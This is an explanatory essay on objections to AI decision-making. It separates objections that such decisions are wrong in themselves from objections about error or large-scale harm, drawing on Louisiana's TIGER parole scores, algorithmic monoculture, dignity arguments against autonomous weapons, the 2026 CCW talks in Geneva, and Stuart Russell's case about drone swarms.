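# Objections to AI Decisions as Wrong in Themselves and as Dangerous at Scale

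## How the two kinds of objection differ

Governments, companies and armies use computer systems to make or shape decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview, who stays in prison and, with some weapons, who gets attacked. People oppose this for several reasons, two of which are easy to confuse. One is that a machine should not make certain decisions at all, however well it makes them. The other is that machine decisions could do very great harm, because a single decision has vast consequences, because there are so many decisions, or because their errors occur together. The same person often gives both reasons, but they call for different remedies, and evidence that settles one may have no bearing on the other.

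A parole case from Louisiana is open to both kinds of objection. In 2024 Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, was waiting for a hearing before the state parole board. He had served more than half of a 20-year sentence on drug charges and had a clean disciplinary record. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote to him that he no longer qualified. A scoring system called TIGER had rated him a moderate risk of reoffending, and a new law allows only prisoners with a low rating to go before the board. TIGER relies mostly on facts about a prisoner's past, such as age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole violations, and doesn't account for anything the prisoner has since done to reform. ProPublica, which investigated the law with the newsroom Verite News, reported in April 2025 that about 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had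 moderate or high ratings, though some of them were ineligible for parole for other reasons.

An intrinsic objection is the claim that it is wrong in itself for a machine to make a certain decision, even if the machine decides without error and little harm could follow. For example, someone might object to using a formula to decide whether a prisoner has changed enough to go home, because other people should judge that after hearing him, even if the formula's score were right every time.

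The complaint might instead be that TIGER misjudges people. A tool of this kind can predict that 40 out of 100 prisoners will reoffend without identifying which 40. In 2021, when the board could still disregard a rating, it unanimously paroled Alonzo Allen, who had the same score as Alexander and a similar record. Nearly four years later, Allen was working full time as a truck driver and had kept to the terms of his release. One success is weak evidence about the error rate, since many people at moderate risk never reoffend. Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor at the University of Virginia, adds that using drug convictions and work history brings racial and economic disparities into the score. These are performance objections, meaning objections that the machine decides individual cases badly, through error or bias.

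The third complaint concerns the other 13,000 people, not just Alexander. One formula and one cut-off now govern all of them, so an error in one of the formula's weights affects everybody that weight applies to. A scale-of-harm objection is that machine decisions are unacceptable because they could cause very great total harm. ProPublica later counted 185 prisoners paroled in Louisiana in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, down from 858 in the two years before. But the score is only one cause of that drop. The same law required unanimous votes and a longer clean record, Landry had appointed five of the board's seven members, and the pool of eligible prisoners had been shrinking since 2020.

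### Two questions and four answers

Two hypothetical questions distinguish these kinds of objection. The perfect-performance question is whether an objection would remain if the machine did its task without error. The small-harm question is whether it would remain if the worst total harm that could follow were small. Both questions apply to individual reasons rather than to the people who give them, because one person may well have several reasons.

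| Would it remain if the machine made no errors? | Would it remain if the worst total harm were small? | Kind of objection |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Intrinsic |
| No | Yes | Performance |
| No | No | Scale of harm: feared failure |
| Yes | No | Scale of harm: feared misuse or concentration of power |

"Harm" here means what happens to people as a result of the decision, such as months in prison, injuries, deaths or lost income. It excludes any wrong in the decision itself. If it included that wrong, nobody could grant that the harm was small and still have an intrinsic objection, and the small-harm question would be useless.

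An objection can survive the perfect-performance question and still be about danger rather than principle, as the case of weapons shows. Suppose a state owns armed drones that never hit the wrong person. This would reassure anyone who feared only malfunctions, but someone worried about the ruler's power may be more frightened than before. A ruler who wants to kill ten thousand opponents has always needed many people willing to do it, and some of them refuse. With the perfect drones, the ruler needs nobody's agreement. The person who fears this answers yes to the perfect-performance question, as does someone who thinks that killing by machine is an affront to human dignity. The small-harm question distinguishes the two objections. If there were only one such drone and it could do little damage, the fear about power would go away, but the objection about dignity would remain.

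Facial recognition raises the same worry in peacetime. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, argues that evening out a system's error rates between racial groups does not address the fears of people who think it will be used for oppression. Better accuracy may even make things worse from their point of view. In a 2018 draft study for the Council of Europe, the legal scholar Karen Yeung wrote that profiling, though often very accurate, depends on mass surveillance, which erodes the conditions that make privacy possible for anyone. The combined harm can be great even if no single use is very harmful. The study quotes the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, which says that each new application gets its own small debate, security or commerce mostly wins, and privacy shrinks a little further each time.

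Tony Marabella, a former judge who sat on Louisiana's parole board, said that a moderate rating from TIGER alone would not have made him turn a prisoner down. Board members who think like that are an obstacle to a governor who wants fewer releases. A statutory cut-off removes that obstacle, and it would do so just as effectively if TIGER were flawless.

In the policy debate, alignment means making AI systems reliably act as intended and within acceptable values. It bears directly on the fear that AI will fail, but less clearly on the fear that people will misuse it, because a weapon that does what a murderous owner intends still meets the "as intended" half of the definition. A human in the loop is a person who must approve, or can override, a machine's decision before it takes effect. Louisiana's parole board had this role until 2024. It had used TIGER scores since 2018 but could release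 people in spite of them. Many laws offer something weaker. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 19 policies on fully automated decisions and finds that 12 give people a right to human intervention, which lets them appeal to a person afterwards while the machine's decision stands.

The perfect-performance question is ambiguous because "its task" can mean different things. TIGER might predict reoffending perfectly and still ignore everything a prisoner has done to reform. Someone who objects to that will say the objection remains, and will sound like an intrinsic objector. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* treats this as a mismatch between the target a system predicts and the goal the decision is meant to serve. The remedy is to ask the question again about a system with a better target. If the objector would accept a score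 that weighed rehabilitation properly, the complaint was about performance. Some people will reply that mercy or desert has no correct value for a machine to compute. Their objection is intrinsic, and the idea of a machine doing this task without error makes little sense to them.

### Why it matters that errors come together

If 10,000 decisions each have a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent (one doesn't make another more or less likely), the expected number of errors is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. The standard deviation, which measures the spread around that number, is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. The count will nearly always fall between 70 and 130, and in practice it will never reach 200.

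If all 10,000 decisions instead depend on one component that has a 1% chance of being faulty, a fault makes every decision wrong, and without one every decision is right. Each person still runs a 1% risk and the expected number of errors is still 100, but there is now a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of 10,000. The standard deviation rises from about 10 to about 995.

Most real systems lie somewhere in between. If every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (1 + 9,999ρ). If ρ is 0.01, which is far too weak to notice in any two cases, the standard deviation is about 100, ten times what it would be if the errors were independent. The average error rate is 1% whatever the correlation, so a buyer who asks only for that rate won't learn how correlated the errors are or how much their total can vary.

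Computer scientists call the use of one model by many institutions algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with fields planted with a single crop. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the concern in 2021, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises it as one of perfectly correlated errors. That description is right when several institutions use the same model to assess one person from the same file, but too strong when one model assesses 10,000 different people. In that case, a fault will usually affect only those who share some feature, such as an old parole violation.

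When institutions share a model, its errors fall repeatedly on the same people. If three banks each wrongly refuse 1% of good borrowers and their errors are independent, one good borrower in a million gets three refusals. If all three use the same model, one in a hundred does. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason to measure the chance that several models fail the same person, as well as how often each one fails. Shared hiring software raises the same problem, and a shared sentencing tool would too. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) argues that an algorithm more accurate than any alternative can still lower the overall quality of decisions once every court adopts it.

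When the expected number of errors is the same, whether their spread matters depends on how harm grows with the number of errors. If 10,000 wrongful refusals are exactly 100 times as bad as 100, a shared fault is no worse on average than independent errors. The worry makes sense if they are more than 100 times as bad, and they often would be, because institutions can correct only so many errors at a time. Louisiana's board held 1,785 hearings in the two years before Landry took office. At that pace, it would need about six weeks to rehear 100 cases and eleven years to rehear 10,000. However, a shared fault is easier to notice than scattered ones, and a single fix stops it everywhere, whereas someone has to find 100 unrelated mistakes one at a time.

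An intrinsic objector who thinks it is wrong for a machine to refuse parole would count 10,000 refusals as 10,000 wrongs, even if the machine made no errors. Philosophers disagree about whether that is worse than one wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* explains that some philosophers deny that wrongs to different people add up, because nobody suffers the total. Few accept this view, since by the same reasoning five deaths would be no worse than one. An intrinsic objector does not have to settle the question, because a single wrong is enough to object to.

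### Absolute and defeasible constraints

Moral philosophers use the word "constraint" for a rule that forbids an act even when the act would bring about more good. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, contrast two views of constraints. Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally treated the constraint against intentionally killing an innocent person as absolute, so it holds whatever the consequences. Other philosophers treat constraints as defeasible, which means that they carry great weight and normally forbid an act, but give way when enough harm would otherwise follow, especially when nothing else will avert a catastrophe.

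A rule against machines refusing parole could be absolute or defeasible. Suppose human boards mistakenly release more dangerous people than the machine would, and some number of people die each year as a result. An absolutist would keep the rule however many died, while someone who holds it defeasibly would want to know the number, since enough deaths could justify abandoning the rule.

It is notoriously hard to say how many lives must be at stake before breaking such a rule is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple version, with one fixed threshold for every rule, and a sliding one, on which graver wrongs take more harm to justify. On the sliding version, a rule against machines that kill could take far more harm to override than a rule against machines that refuse parole. Neither version explains why the threshold should be a thousand lives rather than nine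 hundred. Critics also suspect that a rule which yields to large enough consequences is really a form of consequentialism, the view that only results matter. But the alternative is to uphold the rule however many people die as a result, which is probably not what most people mean when they call a machine's decision wrong in itself.

A defeasible intrinsic objection can look like a scale-of-harm objection because both involve great harm. In a scale-of-harm objection, the harm comes from using the machine and is the reason to refuse it. In a defeasible intrinsic objection, the harm comes from not using the machine and is a reason to use it despite the objection.

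Someone with a defeasible objection may well accept a perfect machine and still think something is wrong with it, because the better the machine performs, the more is lost by keeping humans in charge. The perfect-performance question therefore has to establish whether the reason for objecting survives, even if other reasons outweigh it. Huq (2020) gives a real example of such a loss in *A Right to a Human Decision*. Under community pressure, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes and went back to human judgement, which had a far lower hit rate.

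### Yeung's division, and why it does not match

Karen Yeung (2019), in *Why worry about decision-making by machine?*, sorts the worries differently, into three groups. Concerns about process include having no one to take responsibility, no chance to take part or contest the result, no reasons given, and dehumanised treatment. Concerns about outcomes include error and bias. The third group covers the use of such systems to predict people's behaviour and personalise the services they get. Concerns about process do not correspond to intrinsic objections, nor do concerns about outcomes correspond to objections about the scale of harm.

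Objections to error and bias are performance objections, whether the failures affect one prisoner or 10,000. This category, which is about outcomes, therefore doesn't distinguish isolated failures from correlated ones.

The process group is more mixed. Some of its objections are plainly intrinsic. *Brief book review* (2021), a notice of the volume in which the chapter appeared, quotes Yeung's remark that such decisions may infringe people's right to dignity and respect "without necessarily generating material harm or damage", which is a yes to both questions. The lack of an appeal, also a process objection, is only partly intrinsic. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an automated system for deciding who gets a state-provided caregiver, in which an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. Anyone hearing an appeal would have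 seen the absurdity at once. Much of the value of appeals lies in catching such mistakes, and would disappear if the machine never made any. Appeals also reveal shared faults when many people bring the same complaint, so their absence matters for scale as well. The intrinsic part is the conviction that a person about to lose something important should get a hearing even if it changes nothing.

The legal scholar Tal Zarsky divides the objections differently, into those about efficiency and those about fairness, in a 2015 paper summarised in a post from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Zarsky finds objections about accuracy fairly weak, since the human alternative may be even less accurate, and those about dignity and autonomy the hardest to answer. This is to be expected, because engineers can reduce errors, but doing so doesn't answer an objection that never depended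 on them. Huq considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision (accuracy, participation and reasons, individual treatment, and wider harms) and concludes that none of them justifies such a right in general. Huq instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which is a good reply to objections about performance but doesn't address the objection that AI decisions are wrong in themselves.

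Some process complaints are not about machines. A clerk could have worked out Alexander's rating by hand from a printed table of points, and the 2024 law would still have denied Alexander a hearing. Anyone who would be equally angry in that case is objecting to the law, so replacing the software with a person would not resolve the complaint.

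## Weapons that select human targets and the argument from dignity

Many people object to autonomous weapons because a machine takes the place of a person, whereas replacing TIGER with a clerk would have changed little for Louisiana's prisoners. Philosophers and lawyers have probably developed intrinsic objections to these weapons more fully than to any other use of AI, and diplomats in Geneva have discussed rules for the weapons since 2014.

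### What an autonomous weapon is

The pilot of an ordinary armed drone watches a video feed and decides when to fire. An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without a person choosing each one or deciding when to fire. The operators of the Israeli Harpy, for example, choose an area and launch the weapon, which circles there until it detects a radar and then dives into it.

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems agreed on a definition of these systems, which Aurel Sari quotes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The definition covers any combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging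 [attacking] a target" without intervention by a human operator and with loss of life as the result.

According to a UN transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. It covers a system that officers tell to look for a class of target and allow to choose among them, but apparently not one they send against a particular enemy formation they have already picked out. Sari thinks the wording is loose enough to include a sensor that might pass data to such a weapon.

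Most of the moral arguments concern weapons that select people as targets, though the definition also covers weapons that attack crewed ships or tanks.

### The argument from dignity

In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council that it might be inherently wrong to let autonomous weapons decide whom to kill, even if they could obey the laws of war and would save lives on balance. If so, Heyns said, no amount of technical skill could make it acceptable.

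The philosopher Peter Asaro had given a reason for thinking so a year earlier, in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He argued, roughly, that killing a person is wrong unless something justifies it, so whoever kills must judge whether this killing is justified. That judgement involves understanding what it is to end a life. A machine lacks that understanding and only compares sensor readings with a stored pattern. On this view, when a machine selects the victim, nobody has made the judgement, and the death is arbitrary even if a conscientious soldier would have picked the same target.

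Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, quote a later paper in which Asaro calls deaths caused by such weapons "meaningless and arbitrary". In their own version of the argument, a machine that kills reduces its victim to a data point, whether the victim is a soldier or a civilian.

Heyns added in later work that someone facing a human enemy can at least hope for mercy. If mercy matters here, it matters because a person shows it, not because it improves the target's odds of survival. An engineer could improve those odds by programming a weapon to spare one target in fifty at random, but few people would think better of the weapon.

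One reply is that many ordinary weapons don't recognise their victims either. An artillery crew fires at a map reference several miles away and never sees who is there. If being killed by something that can't recognise you as a person violates your dignity, shelling has violated people's dignity for over a century. A defender can answer that the gunners at least decided to hit that place at that moment, for a reason they could give, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its victim after the last human decision. But a mine's victim is also determined after the last human decision, since whoever lays it doesn't know who will step on it, or whether anyone will.

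An objector could condemn mines as well, as most states have done with anti-personnel mines. However, Rosert and Sauer note that the campaign against mines won by describing them as weapons that couldn't distinguish soldiers from innocent civilians, which is a complaint about performance. The mine ban is therefore not much evidence that governments accept the dignity argument.

Another reply is that "dignity" has several meanings, as Amanda Sharkey explained in a 2018 survey of this debate. If dignity is a worth that nobody can lose, a machine can't take it away. If it means not dying in a degrading way, a quick death from an accurate machine may be better than burning to death after a strike a human ordered. The argument seems to need a third meaning, from Kant, in which respecting people's dignity means never treating them merely as things.

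Rosert and Sauer answer that the laws of war already depend on vague terms such as "civilian" and "unnecessary suffering". They do, but people who argue over who counts as a civilian still agree that a child asleep at home is one. People disagree about even the central case for dignity: whether a perfectly accurate machine violates it.

Rosert and Sauer also answer the objection that the dead are dead, whoever or whatever killed them. They reply that the difference matters to the dying person, and even more to the society that does the killing. They argue that a country may lose touch with basic humanitarian norms if no soldier has to carry the burden of having killed. Only the claim about the dying person is intrinsic, because the claim about society is a prediction about the effects of using such weapons widely. That prediction may well be true, but it wouldn't count against a single use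 with no further effects.

Kant's meaning also leaves it unclear who does the wrong. A machine, like a falling rock, has no attitude to anybody, so if someone has treated the victim as a thing, it must be whoever sent the machine.

### Respect for the enemy

In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) asks whether anything would be wrong with using autonomous weapons even if they could identify military targets reliably. He grants that they might do so, perhaps better than people, in submarine warfare, air combat or attacks on air defences, where there are few civilians and military targets have distinctive signatures.

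The argument starts from Thomas Nagel's explanation of why soldiers may not attack civilians. Nagel held that even in war, whatever one person intentionally does to another must be "aimed at him as a subject" and express an attitude that the other person could recognise. Firing at a soldier who is firing at you can meet this standard, but killing his children to break his morale can't, because it uses them as a means of putting pressure on him. Killing in war is therefore permissible only within a certain relationship between two people. Sparrow argues that this relationship is missing when a robot selects the target, and that in a sense nobody has decided that the victim should die.

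Sparrow then concedes that this argument works only if the robot does the killing. No weapon is yet a moral agent, and until one is, it may be more accurate to say that an officer uses the robot to kill people. The relationship would then hold between the officer and the victims. The officer doesn't know who they will be, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. If a missile strike can be compatible with respect for the enemy, it is hard to explain why a robot's attack couldn't be.

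Sparrow responds that the more advocates praise a weapon's ability to make complex decisions by itself, the less convincing it is to call the weapon a mere tool. That is a fair criticism of how some advocates promote these weapons, but it doesn't restore the argument, because many of the weapons now in development are plausibly just tools, as Sparrow accepts.

The remaining argument appeals to convention. Mutilating a dead soldier causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. What counts as mutilation or contempt depends partly on shared understandings, which vary and change. Sparrow thinks most people already see sending a robot to kill someone as treating that person like vermin, and cites a survey that found strong public hostility to the idea. If they do see it that way, an officer who sends the robot expresses disrespect, even though the officer is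 the one who kills.

This version is still an intrinsic objection, since neither accuracy nor a small death toll would remove the disrespect. But it depends on attitudes that could change. People once thought submarine attacks on merchant ships were barbaric and then got used to them, and people might get used to robots too. Sparrow admits that the case is "(much) weaker than critics of these systems might prefer" but considers it strong enough to support a treaty, partly because many people once thought chemical weapons legitimate too. A ban would help create the convention it enforces, which Sparrow finds intellectually unsettling. This seems less strange for a rule about respect than for a rule about poison, which does harm whatever anyone thinks of it.

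### Responsibility and the right reasons

In an earlier paper, *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks soldiers who have already surrendered. The programmers may have warned that the weapon sometimes chooses the wrong target, and if it learns from experience, they couldn't have predicted what it would do. The commander sent it into battle but didn't choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that it is wrong to use the weapon if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

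The usual reply is that the commander remains responsible because they knowingly took the risk. Similarly, someone who keeps a tiger in the garden is to blame if it bites a visitor, even though the tiger chose whom to bite. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the experts in Geneva dated December 2025, takes the same position, with a provision that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Writing this into law wouldn't prove that it is fair to the commander, but it would give commanders a strong reason not to release weapons they can't predict. By 2016 Sparrow suspected that the responsibility argument relied on a more demanding idea of autonomy than many real weapons would meet.

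Most of the responsibility argument also disappears if the weapon makes no errors, because there would be no wrongful killings, such as a massacre of surrendering soldiers, for anyone to answer for. One might still think someone should answer for the lawful killing of enemy soldiers, but the officer who ordered the attack seems a good candidate. The argument is therefore largely about how well the weapon performs, though people often present it alongside dignity as a matter of principle.

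In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that weapons that select human targets are objectionable even if they work perfectly. They compare such a weapon to a soldier who enlists out of racial hatred but obeys every rule and kills only people whom a decent soldier would also have killed. Sending him to war still seems wrong, because he doesn't kill for the reasons that make the killing permissible. A machine has no reasons at all, so the same objection applies to it.

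The comparison is weaker than it seems, because the racist soldier has bad reasons, while a machine merely lacks good ones, as a bullet does. Armies also don't examine conscripts' motives. A soldier who fires because a sergeant shouted, without considering whether the cause is just, hasn't obviously wronged the person he hits. Just war theory requires right intention, but traditionally of those who decide to go to war rather than of everyone who pulls a trigger. Purves and colleagues also hold that saving enough lives could outweigh the lack of right reasons, so their objection is defeasible.

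Arguments from respect, responsibility and right reasons are all weaker if the killer is an officer using the machine rather than the machine itself, because an officer can have reasons, can show respect or fail to, and can answer for what happens. The question then is how much the officer must decide in advance. An officer who releases a weapon over a stretch of the front for ten minutes has decided far more about who will die than one who releases it over a province for a month. On this view, the arguments support tight limits on time and area more clearly than they support a total ban.

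### Putting dignity before distinction

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have mostly argued that machines can't tell civilians from soldiers. The laws of war require attackers to make this distinction, and the same complaint had already helped produce treaties against anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Rosert and Sauer agree that current machines can't make the distinction, but they think campaigners should put the argument from dignity first.

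One of their reasons is that better sensors and software could defeat the argument from distinction, as supporters of autonomous weapons already point out. Another is that if the only problem is that civilians might die, then it is fine for a machine to kill soldiers, an implication that people who use the argument shouldn't welcome. The argument also leaves room for compromises, such as allowing the weapons on the high seas or in marked-off zones with no civilians.

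Events have borne out the first point. When states met in September 2026 to prepare for the CCW's five-yearly review conference, the Russian delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said that these weapons could reduce harm, according to the UN transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Unlike opponents who rely on dignity, those who rely on distinction have to answer this claim with evidence about accuracy, which may get less favourable every year.

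Evidence can't defeat the dignity argument, but it can't do much to support it either, so the argument is unlikely to persuade a government that doesn't already share the intuition. Rosert and Sauer rely partly on the public's visceral reaction, which is a good reason to use an argument in a campaign but not a reason to believe it. They aim to stigmatise the weapons, but at the September meeting the Indian delegate warned states against stigmatising emerging technologies.

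### What a treaty would have to ban

Anyone who accepts the dignity argument should want a treaty that forbids machines to select people as targets, however accurately they do so. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has drafted such a provision in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It would prohibit weapons that respond to the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, and weapons whose target profile represents a person. The 1997 mine treaty defines an anti-personnel mine in almost the same words as the first category. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots also wants a ban on systems that target people, as does Human Rights Watch in its 1 September statement to the experts, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

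The ICRC's reasons, though, mostly concern performance and misuse rather than dignity. It finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't pose a significant risk of unlawful killing, including of soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces will adopt the weapons and that criminals and armed groups will get hold of them, and better accuracy wouldn't remove those fears. The paper mentions ethical concerns without spelling them out, although Rosert and Sauer credit the ICRC with drawing attention to dignity in 2018.

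The ICRC's limit on targets reflects this difference in reasons. It would let autonomous weapons attack objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This makes good sense as a way to avoid mistakes, because a tank will almost certainly still be a military object when the weapon strikes, whereas a bus that carried troops in the morning may be full of civilians by the afternoon.

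The ICRC's distinction between targeting people and targeting objects is odd from the point of view of dignity. A tank has a crew of three or four, and a warship can have hundreds of people aboard. If it is an affront for a machine to select and kill a soldier standing in a field, it is hard to see how climbing into a tank would change that. A machine that classifies only the tank arguably doesn't reduce anyone to a data point, but failing to register the crew at all hardly seems more respectful. A consistent believer in the dignity argument should probably regard the ICRC's proposal as the most that states might accept, and not as a full account of which weapons are wrong.

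### How the Geneva drafts justified human control

The drafts didn't include even that much. In the text of 18 December 2025, the experts gave a legal reason for human control. They wrote that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was necessary to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with international law, in particular international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). Ethics appeared further down, in a list of measures states should take to secure that control. Weapons should operate under a responsible chain of command, with "assessment of legal obligations by a human" and "due regard for ethical considerations".

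That sentence already separated the two kinds of duty. A human has to assess what the law requires, but ethical considerations get only due regard, and the draft doesn't say who must give it. Another part of the text covered measures such as testing, training and preventing bias. The experts introduced these as things that states should do "in addition to their legal obligations", which marked them as good practice. In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked the group to delete the phrase so that the measures could become the basis of legal rules.

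In September, however, the experts changed the final report at the insistence of certain states, including Russia and the United States, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The group cut the reference to ethical considerations, along with those to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also replaced references to international law as a whole with references to humanitarian law alone. These changes left legal compliance as the only justification for human control.

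The narrowing to humanitarian law weakens the dignity argument because the group left out human rights law, which Rosert and Sauer consider the most relevant body of law for judging whether a machine may kill. At the preparatory meeting a few days later, Panama's delegate regretted that ethical considerations had been dropped. The delegates of Russia, the United States, China, India, France and the United Kingdom also spoke but did not mention them.

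Suppose a weapon could always tell soldiers from civilians and always recognised a surrender. If human control serves only to ensure compliance with the law, it is not obvious why this weapon would need it. An intrinsic objector could reply that the law itself requires human judgement. The December draft included the principle that humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals, "not on machines". Perhaps, then, a person must weigh the expected civilian deaths against the military advantage, and a machine that reaches the right answer hasn't done so on anyone's behalf. States don't agree on this reading. Before the group adopted its report, the Turkish delegate said for the record that references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing law and don't require constant direct human control.

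The December draft came closest to the argument from dignity in a passage that kept both civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". This is the Martens clause, which dates from 1899. Campaigners often use it to turn moral revulsion into a legal argument. Rosert and Sauer doubt this is wise, because lawyers disagree about what the clause does and campaigners end up in another legal dispute.

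The draft's practical limits may have mattered more to an objector than its principles. States were to restrict the types of targets a weapon could attack by itself, the area and duration of its operation, and the number of attacks it could make. Limits on time and area leave more of the decisions to the officer. A limit on the number of attacks is also relevant to a separate danger stressed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a few people could use such weapons to kill enormous numbers.

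### The November 2026 mandate

By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the figure at 98 midway through the review conference in November. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes two plans for the negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the subject at the conference, proposed 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

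The conference accepted neither plan. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Talks on a binding treaty broke down just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, after an all-night session. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's report, attributes the collapse to Russia, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes it to both Russia and the United States. The parties settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may have no legal force. The title of Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) describes this outcome fairly.

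The positions that governments and organisations took in the months before the vote show how small a part the intrinsic objection played.

| | What they wanted | Main reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | No new restrictions; each state decides how to exercise human control | Existing law is enough, and the weapons could reduce harm |
| United States | Several more years of expert work on how existing law applies | The legal and technical questions need more time |
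| China | A mandate acceptable to everyone | Rules should develop along with the technology |
| India | Continued discussion, without stigma | The technology is changing fast, and states face different threats |
| Türkiye | No step towards a binding treaty | Existing law already sets the standard |
| Austria | A binding protocol, soon | Humans must always stay in control, and the law must be clear |
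| Panama | A binding protocol | Protection of victims, compliance with the law, and ethics |
| ICRC | A binding treaty with a ban on targeting people | Risk of unlawful killing, use by police, and misuse |
| Human Rights Watch | A binding treaty with a ban on targeting people | Legal, ethical, accountability and security concerns |

Austria's demand that humans always stay in control could equally come from a belief that letting machines decide whom to kill is wrong in itself or from a fear of what uncontrolled weapons would do. Governments seldom say publicly which objection they hold, and they don't need to choose while both lead to the same vote. They would have to choose if offered a treaty that allowed accurate machines to kill soldiers but banned all other autonomous weapons.

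Supporters of a stricter treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as other states did with mines and cluster munitions after talks there failed. In 2019 Rosert and Sauer thought this quite likely, and advised campaigners to be ready to put dignity first when it happened, since other UN bodies are more receptive to that argument. In September Russia, South Africa and South Korea spoke against splitting up the talks. A treaty made elsewhere could include a ban on targeting people, because no single state could veto it. But Russia and the United States would be unlikely to sign, so any influence on their armies would have to come through stigma.

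## Mass attack, escalation and nuclear launch

In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes preparing to address the Geneva talks in 2015 with an argument that might persuade governments opposed to a treaty. He doubted that appeals to morality and honour would sway governments that distrust each other's morality and honour, so he appealed to their self-interest. His argument rests on how many people autonomous weapons could kill, and it would hold even if there were nothing wrong with a machine choosing the victims.

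### Weapons without operators

Russell first argues that a weapon with no human operator only has to be big enough to carry a camera, a processor and an explosive charge. A tank, by contrast, needs room for a crew, and an army has to train, feed and transport every soldier who carries a gun. Russell imagines a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill someone at close range. A shipping container might hold a million of them.

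Removing the operator also removes a limit on how many weapons a few people can use. Russell pointed out in *Robots in war* (2016) that a million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, and that supporting those soldiers takes practically a whole country. Large remotely piloted drones can need up to 15 people each. If nobody has to supervise the individual weapons, a few people can launch as many as they can afford. Computer scientists call a system scalable if it can do a thousand times as much with a thousand times the hardware. Russell concludes that autonomy makes killing scalable, and that small autonomous weapons would therefore be weapons of mass destruction that spread as easily as rifles.

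Russell guessed in evidence to the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that such a weapon could cost as little as a landmine, about £6. That seems too low, since a landmine has no motors, battery or camera, but the argument holds at higher prices too. At £100 each, a million would cost £100 million, which any state and the richest armed groups could afford.

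The weapons don't have to be reliable either. Russell thinks one that works 80% of the time would satisfy most armies, which could send three if they were worried about failure. If the three fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. But a jammer that stops one will probably stop the other two. Correlated errors, which harm people assessed by a shared hiring or parole system, may therefore be the best hope of people attacked by a swarm.

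### Why better targeting makes it worse

Nuclear weapons kill everyone nearby and leave a radioactive ruin, so they are less useful to an attacker who wants to take the city. A swarm could kill only the men of military age, or only one ethnic group, and leave the buildings intact. Using a swarm also doesn't cross an obvious threshold, as a nuclear explosion does. Russell points out that deaths in a conflict could rise gradually from ten to a thousand to a hundred thousand, with no single step that shocks the world into stopping it.

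In the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), the drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn says that armies gave up chemical and biological weapons partly because they couldn't control them. A change of wind, for example, might blow gas back over their own troops. He argues that drones that delivered a chemical agent precisely would weaken that reason for not using it.

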